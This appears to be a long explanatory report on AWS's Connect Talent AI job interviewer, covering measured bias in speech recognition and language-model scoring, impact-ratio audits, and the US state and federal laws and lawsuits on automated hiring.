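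Applicants outside the Philippines may be less willing to be interviewed by AI. Most of those surveyed there expected AI to benefit them and society, and those who did were more likely to choose Anna. British and American job seekers seem more sceptical, and in a tight labour market they can apply to another employer. Both factors could raise the refusal rate above 5%, though nobody has measured it for seasonal jobs.

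The difference in scoring may matter most. PSG's recruiters reviewed the interviews themselves and took their time. A Connect Talent recruiter gets a score and may never open most of the transcripts. An employer that wants the results PSG got would have to copy PSG's process, including reading the transcripts, and would then save less time than AWS's slogan implies.

A retailer could find out more by randomly assigning half of its applicants to recruiters and half to Connect Talent, then counting how many in each group start the job and how many are still there at Christmas. A small trial would reveal any serious dropout problem, but the retailer would need about 12,000 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in offers as small as PSG's. Few retailers interview that many people in a season, but AWS could pool applicants from several customers.

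## Bias in AI interviews and how it is measured

AWS bases its case for fairness on consistency. In its FAQs, it argues that judging the first and the thousandth applicant by the same criteria "helps reduce human preconceptions", and its product page promises applicants "consistent, objective evaluation". The software also hides applicants' names from recruiters. Vendors of such software generally dispute that AI introduces bias, according to TechTarget. Pasquale DeMaio is more cautious, conceding that nobody can prove all bias is gone. DeMaio told SiliconANGLE that the aim was to give customers "good guardrails" and a view of where bias might be entering.

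Critics reply that a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 20 recruiters interview 150 applicants each, and one of them marks down people with foreign accents. That recruiter can harm at most 150 people. An AI interviewer with the same fault could harm anyone with a foreign accent among all 3,000, as well as applicants at other employers that use the software. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Invisible Filters* that AI screening could shut out qualified people because they don't talk in the way the model rates highly.

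On the other hand, a fault that repeats 3,000 times is easier to find and fix than the separate habits of 20 recruiters, if someone looks for it.

### The résumé tool that Amazon abandoned

Amazon once had to look for this kind of fault in its own software. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés.

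The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". The American Civil Liberties Union explains in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Hiding names would not have solved this, because the penalties applied to other words.

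Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but it couldn't be sure the models would not find other ways to discriminate. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. One of Dastin's sources said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity. Amazon does not appear to have said whether any of that work went into Connect Talent.

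A language model that scores answers against a rubric doesn't need to be trained on the employer's past hires, because the rubric describes a good applicant in words a recruiter can read and change. An employer with an all-male workforce could therefore use the model without training it to prefer men.

However, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it can pick up associations between the way people talk and how clever or polite they are. Amazon's team could trace the old tool's bias to one company's files, but an employer using Connect Talent can't inspect the language model's training data, so it has to test the scores. Past hiring could also still introduce bias. AWS describes its skills assessments as informed by "decades of hiring data", and if Amazon chose questions because its past hires did well on them, the make-up of that workforce may affect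 who passes.

### How biased people are

An employer that buys an AI interviewer is usually replacing a human one, so the AI's bias needs comparing with a recruiter's.

The best evidence of human discrimination comes from experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two large American studies. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that about 9.7% of applications with distinctively white names got a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points across about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

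These experiments measure who gets a call, not how interviewers judge applicants. Huffcutt and Roth (1998) pooled earlier research on interviews and found that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white applicants on average. At that gap, the average Black or Hispanic applicant would score below about 60% of white applicants. The difference was smaller in highly structured interviews. Unlike the fictitious applicants in the experiments, these were real people with different experience and skills, so the difference may not all be bias.

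This supports AWS's argument for structured interviews, though not for AI in particular. The Philippine experiment compared AI and human interviewers more directly. Fewer applicants reported gender discrimination by the AI than by the human interviewers, but the experiment didn't test AI scoring.

### Questions that favour some applicants

The choice of questions and competencies can bias an interview before it starts. The furniture shop's question about an angry customer puts school leavers at a disadvantage, and needlessly requiring "excellent communication skills" of a warehouse picker would do the same to people who speak English as a second language. Better speech recognition and scoring can't correct a badly chosen competency, because they would only measure it more accurately.

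### Whose words the software gets wrong

The best-known study of speech recognition and race, by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found more errors for Black American speakers (*This Wasn't Made for Me*, 2026). The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (Scott, Liang and colleagues, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, 2025). At those rates, 1,000 words of speech would produce about 350 errors for a Black applicant and 190 for a white applicant.

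In 2022, Scott and colleagues also tested four of the five companies' systems themselves, using recordings of 16 people from the Pacific Northwest who read out single words in a fixed sentence. Four speakers came from each of four groups, one of which was the Yakama, a Native American people.

| Recogniser | White | Black | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
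| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's recogniser made the fewest errors with every group, and the difference between Black and white speakers was only two points. But it made nearly twice as many errors with Mexican American speakers as with white speakers. Each group had four people, so one unusual voice could change these figures a lot. Amazon has also probably updated the software since. Scott and colleagues linked many of the errors to how people pronounce vowels, so an applicant can't avoid those errors by choosing simpler words.

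Conversation is much harder to transcribe than single words. In *Decoding disparities*, a study of nurses talking with patients at home, Amazon's general speech recogniser had an average word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. For utterances of fewer than five words the rate was 86%, mainly because the software attributed words to the wrong person. That shouldn't happen if Connect Talent records the applicant and the interviewer separately, but it could still mistranscribe applicants who say "mm-hm" or "uh-uh" instead of "yes" or "no". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical research, reports that Google's and Amazon's systems got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time.

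Newer speech recognisers have not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (southern British versus Irish English) to 26 points (mainstream American versus Vietnamese-accented English). The gap shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

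Comparing against the accent with the highest error rate overstates the problem for most non-native speakers, and none of the 16 systems was Amazon's. But Metzger and colleagues also found that the error rate for one accent could rise by as much as 65 points from one system to the next, while it rose much less for the standard accents. An employer could miss such an increase after a software update because the average error rate across all applicants might hardly change.

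Speech recognisers can mistranscribe people who stutter. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on interviews with people who stutter and compared the transcripts with what each speaker meant to say, without the repetitions. The best system got about 14% of words wrong, OpenAI's Whisper about 16%, and two others more than 70%. When one speaker meant to say "I had therapy", the best system wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The study included no fluent speakers, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from stuttering.

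Toyin and colleagues also scored the systems against exact transcripts that kept every repetition, and a different system came first. The choice of transcript matters in hiring because an exact one shows the recruiter that the applicant stutters, even with the name hidden. Tidying the transcript hides the stutter, but the software may change the meaning of what the applicant said.

According to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), speech recognisers also do consistently worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers because developers train them mostly on fluent speech from people without disabilities. Many deaf applicants also couldn't hear the interviewer's questions. AWS's preview FAQs don't mention a text version of the interview, so an employer would need to arrange an alternative.

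None of these studies measured whether the errors changed interview scores, and many errors may not affect them. But if the transcript of the lamp answer makes "my team leader" unrecognisable, the applicant loses the 5.

### Changing only the name, the dialect or the style

To test scoring for bias, researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same. The name is the simplest detail to change. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each pair shared the same education and work history, but one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

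GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names, a slightly larger gap than Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

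Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether such gaps could be due to chance. The test ignores pairs in which both applicants got the same answer. In the remaining 1,396 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model favored the applicant with the white name 953 times and the applicant with the Black name 443 times. If the model had no preference, a split this uneven would be as unlikely as getting 953 heads in 1,396 coin tosses, which practically never happens.

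*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias when four models screened 210 résumés, even with Indian surnames associated with particular castes. Both studies used written applications rather than interviews, and they suggest that name bias in recent models is small and can go in either direction.

How applicants talk may affect their scores more than their names do. In the experiment that most resembles what Connect Talent does, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score anonymised transcripts of job interviews, 99 from India and 95 from the United Kingdom. On a five-point scale, the median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British ones. After adjustment for differences in sentence length, vocabulary and readability, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability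 and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

They then inserted different names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest men or women, upper or lower castes, and northern or southern origins. The names hardly changed the scores, so anonymising the transcripts had removed the cue that affected scores least in this experiment.

The gap between the countries may not be bias, though. The Indian applicants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had better examples to give. No human scored the same transcripts, so it is unclear whether a recruiter would have seen a smaller difference.

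Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by keeping the meaning constant. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a version in standard American English, and had three language models rate both versions on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and more aggressive. The differences grew when a model saw the two versions side by side. Further training reduced some of the differences when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did so less reliably for side-by-side ratings.

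Although tweets are very different from interview answers, the result is a reason to have the model score each applicant separately against the rubric rather than asking it which of two applicants is better. AWS has not said which method Connect Talent uses.

Style can matter even within one dialect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* found a 25% penalty for hedged answers, which seems large compared with the name effects, though the studies measured different things. An employer worried about bias should therefore spend less time on names, which AWS already hides, and more on dialect and style.

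### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Bias at any of these stages can affect who passes the threshold. Auditors usually measure this with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that the selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage.

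Suppose 600 white and 400 Black applicants take the furniture shop's interview, and 150 white and 70 Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 25% and 17.5%, so the impact ratio is 17.5 ÷ 25 = 0.70, and the interview fails the four-fifths rule. It would have just met the rule if ten more Black applicants had passed.

The ratio depends heavily on where the employer sets the threshold. The table is based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve and that one group averages a quarter of a standard deviation below the other, as in Huffcutt and Roth's review of human interviews.

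| Higher-scoring group: share passing | Lower-scoring group: share passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |

The scores are the same in each row. A retailer that accepts nearly every applicant would easily satisfy the rule, while one that accepts only the top tenth would fail it badly, even if experienced people conducted the interviews. An audit at one threshold is therefore little guide to the results at another, and recruiters using Connect Talent can change their threshold at any time.

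### When the ratio misleads

With few applicants, an unbiased interview can fail the ratio test by chance. Suppose 30 people apply, and 6 of the 20 white applicants and 2 of the 10 Black applicants pass. The ratio is 0.67, lower than in the first example. If one more Black applicant had passed, it would have been 1.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If eight "pass" cards and 22 "fail" cards were dealt at random to the 30 applicants, the ten Black applicants would get two passes or fewer in about 45% of deals, so this result is no evidence of bias. The table applies the test to the two examples and to a third with 10,000 applicants.

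| Applicants | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Impact ratio | Probability of so few Black passes by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 150 of 600 | 70 of 400 | 0.70 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,500 of 6,000 | 840 of 4,000 | 0.84 | 0.0002% |

In the last row, the ratio of 0.84 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance would almost never produce a gap that size with so many applicants. If Black applicants had passed at the same rate as white applicants, 160 more of them would have passed. Employers need both the ratio, which measures the size of the difference, and the statistical test, which assesses whether it could be due to chance.

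The ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If 98% of one group and 88% of another pass, the ratio is an acceptable 0.90, yet applicants in the second group are six times as likely to be rejected. This could easily happen with an interview meant to reject only the weakest applicants.

Neither figure shows what caused the difference. One group may have more experience, or the speech recogniser may have mistranscribed the other group's answers. To separate these causes, AWS or an employer could have people with different accents record the same scripted answers, run the recordings through the whole system several times, and compare the scores. Because the words are identical, any consistent difference must come from the software.

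### What AWS has published

AWS already has a format for reporting this kind of information, the AI service card. According to AWS's *Responsible AI*, these cards cover a product's intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on performance. The card for AWS's speech recogniser, *Amazon Transcribe*, recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each use.

AWS does not appear to have published a service card or a bias audit for Connect Talent. The preview terms make customers responsible for monitoring the output for bias, correcting any they find, and keeping whatever audit records the law requires. The terms also mention "AWS' own bias and discrimination mitigation efforts" without describing them.

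This leaves much of the work of measuring bias to employers, who are less able to do it than AWS. A shop that interviews 30 applicants has too few to calculate a meaningful impact ratio, and a large retailer can calculate one only after it has rejected people. AWS could test the software with scripted recordings before selling it, and could combine results from many customers who agree to share them. Until AWS publishes such results, buyers should ask for word error rates by accent and impact ratios at several thresholds.

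## United States law on automated interviews

No US federal statute deals specifically with AI in hiring. Employers must follow general discrimination law, most of it decades old, plus a growing number of state and city rules. TechTarget named Maryland, California, New York City and Illinois as places that regulate AI interviews, and Colorado has since rewritten its law. Some of these rules cover only video interviews or facial recognition, so they don't apply to a product like Connect Talent that interviews by voice. Others cover any software that scores people.

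### When a score counts as a decision

Several of the newer rules apply only if the software has enough influence on who gets hired, and each sets a different bar.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that produces a score or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score equally with other factors can argue that the law doesn't apply.

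California's privacy rules on automated decisions are stricter. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover software that makes a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the score, analyses it with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules exempt most small businesses, but a company with more than about $28 million in annual revenue has to comply.

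Colorado has the lowest threshold for coverage. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the state attorney general's rules, which go further by presuming that a score influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can rebut it by showing that they separately reviewed substantial other information and had enough time and the authority to disagree. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, commenting on an earlier draft in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring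 and Employment Decisions*, thought the presumption would apply to most products that score structured interviews.

If a recruiter has time to read only 150 transcripts from 1,000 completed interviews and uses the score to choose them, all three laws would probably apply to the employer, because the score alone eliminates the other 850 applicants. Reading every transcript could put the employer outside California's rules and perhaps New York's, but would not automatically put it outside Colorado's.

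Colorado passed the first version of its law in 2024, to take effect in February 2026, and then postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. That version required employers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May, which is mainly about notices and applicants' rights. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

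The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final as of 3 December, according to Staney. A court order in a lawsuit by xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has also put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise is not binding and said that businesses need at least 12 months to prepare.

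### Telling applicants

New York City requires employers to notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. The notice must name the qualifications the software will assess and explain how to request an accommodation or another selection process, though the employer doesn't have to offer another process. Employers can put the notice in the job posting or on their careers page. A retailer that posts it ten business days before the first interview can then interview applicants as soon as they apply, so the notice period doesn't have to prevent the hiring "in hours" that AWS promises.

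The city can fine an employer that doesn't give applicants the notice up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each applicant who doesn't get the notice counts as a separate violation, so the fines for 1,000 applicants could reach almost $1.5 million.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. It defines AI broadly enough to include a voice agent. The amendment refers to notifying "an employee", but it also covers recruitment and hiring, so employers would be wise to notify applicants too.

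California's privacy rules require a longer notice, given before or when the employer collects applicants' information. The notice must explain how the software works, what kind of output it produces, how the employer uses that output and what part people play. It must also explain applicants' rights to information and to opt out, and what happens if they opt out.

Colorado requires only a prominent public notice before the interview. If the employer rejects the applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. The adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer, according to Staney.

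A rejected applicant in Colorado can also correct wrong facts and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct doesn't cover the score. An applicant who said "I didn't promise a refund" but whose transcript has "I did promise a refund" could perhaps have the transcript corrected, but would need the human review to get the score changed. The reviewer has to consider primary evidence, presumably the transcript or recording for an interview, and can't simply default to the software's output. Staney reports that employers have to finish the review within 45 days and can't use AI to help with it.

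The interviewing agent does not have to give any of these notices itself. An employer could satisfy New York's rule with a paragraph on its careers page even if the agent never said it was an AI, so Amazon's promise that applicants will know they are talking to one remains useful. Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators of conversational AI to tell users that they are not talking to a person, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It is less clear whether the act covers AI job interviewers.

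### Consent, recordings and voiceprints

Two of the best-known laws on AI interviews cover video and facial recognition, so they have little bearing on Connect Talent's voice interviews. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain the AI and get consent before using it to analyse a video that an applicant has recorded. Employers must also delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Maryland's law, also from 2020, requires a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview. If AWS added a camera to discourage cheating, the Illinois act could apply, and so could Maryland's law if the software also created face templates.

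The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is a more serious concern because it covers voiceprints as biometric identifiers. A company must get a person's written release before collecting their voiceprint. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately. Illinois amended the act in 2024 so that repeated collection from the same person counts as one violation.

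A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a speaker, so an ordinary recording of an interview is not one. An AI interviewer can transcribe and score answers without making a voiceprint, and AWS doesn't mention voiceprints in its preview FAQs. But outsiders can't always tell whether software makes them. In 2022 a federal judge in Chicago let a customer's suit against McDonald's go ahead over software that took spoken drive-through orders, because the customer had plausibly alleged that it extracted identifying features from his voice.

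Employers could break the law by trying to stop cheating. Suppose a retailer worries about stand-ins and adds software that compares the voice in the interview with the voice in a later call. That comparison needs a voiceprint. If the retailer ran the check on 1,000 applicants in Chicago without written releases, it could owe them a total of $1 million, even if it was just careless. Checking an identity document instead would avoid this risk, as long as the check doesn't also scan the applicant's face.

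General laws on recording conversations also matter. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to the recording, and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. Illinois prohibits secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent, while New York requires only one party's consent. Since Connect Talent keeps recordings, the simplest solution is for the agent to tell applicants at the start that the interview is recorded and continue only if they agree.

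### Bias audits

Only New York City requires a bias audit. Before using the software, an employer must have an audit completed by an independent auditor within the past year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require ratios by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still use the software, although anyone who sues could use that ratio as evidence.

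For software that gives scores, the city's method counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This makes audits comparable but can understate the gap between groups when an employer hires few of its applicants. In the previous section's example, the ratio was 0.80 at the median but 0.63 when only the top tenth passed, and the law requires the employer to publish only the ratio at the median.

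An employer that has never used the software can rely on an audit of other employers' data, so AWS could commission one audit for all its new customers. But Connect Talent writes a new interview for every job description. A pooled audit would average over hundreds of different interviews, which would hide the effect of one badly chosen question at one retailer.

Compliance seems to be poor. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found only 18 published audits. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, and some may have decided that they didn't rely on it enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them.

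The New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in the first two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Applicants can also hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software scored their interview, so the low number of complaints is a poor measure of how well employers were complying.

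California doesn't require employers to test for bias. Since October 2025, however, its civil rights rules have made the quality and results of any testing relevant when someone sues for discrimination, and an employer that hasn't tested is in a weaker position.

However, employers often test for bias through their lawyers to keep the results confidential. In the lawsuit against the HR software company Workday, a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's attorneys had curated the data and that attorney-client privilege protected it. An employer that wants credit for its tests in court would normally have to reveal them, so it might do better to commission one set of tests that it is willing to publish.

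### Keeping records

Federal rules require employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. California's civil rights rules require four years and also cover data that an automated system used or produced. For Connect Talent, that data would include transcripts and scores, and probably the interview plan and rubric.

Colorado requires records to be kept for three years. Its law suggests including version identifiers and change logs, which would help if AWS replaced the model behind Connect Talent halfway through a hiring season. The developer must also tell employers, within a reasonable time, about updates likely to affect the output. AWS could do this with public release notes, but only if it also told each employer that it had published them. Employers outside Colorado would benefit from asking for the same notices.

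AWS says on its product page that the software can help employers demonstrate best practices, but it has not published how long it keeps audit logs or whether customers can export them. A retailer that closes its account after the Christmas season still needs its California records four years later.

### Disabled applicants

A voice-only product avoids the laws on faces but makes disability law more important. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 applies to employers with at least 15 employees, who must give disabled applicants reasonable accommodation unless that would cause undue hardship. Under the act, when an applicant's disability affects hearing or speech, a test should measure the intended skills, not the impairment, unless hearing or speaking is the skill being tested.

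If someone who stutters applies for a warehouse picking job, a voice interview could easily measure their speech instead of their ability to do the work. A written interview with the same questions and rubric would be a natural alternative. An employer has a better reason to assess speech for a call-centre job, but it still can't assume that an applicant who stutters would do badly.

California's civil rights regulators warn in their rules that software that analyses tone of voice may discriminate by disability, race, national origin or sex. This is another reason for AWS to confirm that Connect Talent scores only applicants' words.

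In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint about a HireVue interview with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning because automatic captions make mistakes, but Intuit refused, and later denied her the promotion and advised her to practise "active listening". Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use its AI assessment in that interview. A complaint to an agency sets no legal precedent, but an employer using any automated interviewer could refuse a similar request, and could be liable for the refusal even if the scoring was flawless.

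An employer using Connect Talent therefore needs someone to answer such requests before the interview starts. An applicant who finds that an evening interview has no captions should be able to stop without losing the application.

### Answering for discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. AI interviews are more likely to raise disparate impact problems, since few employers would write a rubric that deliberately marks applicants down for their race.

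A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. In the furniture shop's interview from the previous section, 25% of white applicants and 17.5% of Black applicants passed. The rejected applicants would first have to show that the interview caused this gap. The shop would then have to show that the interview was job-related and necessary for the business. For this it would want a job analysis, or data linking scores to job performance, but AWS has not published either for Connect Talent. Even if the shop succeeded, the applicants could win by showing that it had refused to use another method that worked as well with a smaller gap.

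The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over. Employers can defend against claims more easily under this act, because they only have to show they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the act. HR Dive notes that the full federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have said they can't. In March 2026 the judge in the Workday case decided that they can.

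Because Chicago is in the Seventh Circuit, a 55-year-old rejected there can't use the federal act to challenge an interview that happens to favour younger people. But the Illinois amendment of 2026 prohibits AI that has the effect of discriminating on protected grounds, including age, so the same applicant can bring the claim under state law.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing AI selection tools for adverse impact.

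An executive order can direct agencies but can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but if the agency takes no action, they can ask it for permission to sue on their own. The federal retreat from enforcement leaves them without the government's investigators and lawyers, which is a real loss when the evidence is inside a vendor's software. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), suggests that many applicants face another obstacle because they don't know the employer used AI.

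### Employer or vendor

The employer is liable for its hiring decisions even if it bought the software from a vendor. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on AI hiring, is whether the vendor is also liable.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied software.

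In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, as explained in Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The EEOC had supported this theory in a brief that April. Lin reasoned that employers had handed Workday part of a traditional hiring task, because the software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join.

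Her ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the risk for vendors. Workday argued that California's discrimination law could not protect people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere. The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this reasoning Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether the employers are liable. The judge also let a disability claim proceed. The plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave. The judge dismissed a late claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and another that treated Workday as an employer.

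Workday then asked to appeal immediately on the age claim, and the judge refused in July, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

AWS could offer a similar defence, since it leaves the final decision to the recruiter. But Connect Talent drafts the criteria, asks the questions and scores the answers, arguably a larger role in hiring than the screening Workday is accused of. If courts accept the agency theory for Workday, AWS would struggle to argue that it doesn't apply to an AI interviewer. The June ruling on California law is less of a threat, because AWS has its headquarters in Seattle and ran the preview from Virginia and Oregon. Applicants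 in Los Angeles could still rely on California law because they live and apply there. The state's civil rights rules also count companies that screen applicants for an employer as the employer's agents.

When an applicant wins a discrimination case under Colorado law, a statute requires the court to divide fault between the software's developer and the employer according to what each did wrong. The developer is responsible only if the employer used the software as the developer intended or advertised. The statute also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one side's own discrimination to the other. AWS's preview terms left legal compliance to the customer, but in Colorado those terms could not free AWS from its own share of fault for a biased score.

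In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers, in a California court. They argue that Eightfold's match scores, which run from zero to five, are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the law that lets people see and dispute their credit files. If so, employers would need to tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, employers would have to provide a copy and give the applicant time to dispute it. Eightfold says it uses only data that applicants or its customers supply.

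The case against Eightfold depends on whether a company that scores people for employers is like a credit bureau. The plaintiffs say Eightfold added information from elsewhere, which is closer to what a credit bureau does. The argument is weaker against Connect Talent, which scores what applicants say in the employer's own interview. It would become stronger against AWS if Connect Talent started to draw on outside profiles or reuse one employer's interviews for another. The argument appeals to plaintiffs because, instead of proving discrimination, they would only have to show that they never got the required paperwork.

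### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that Colorado probably narrowed its law in response to these federal moves.

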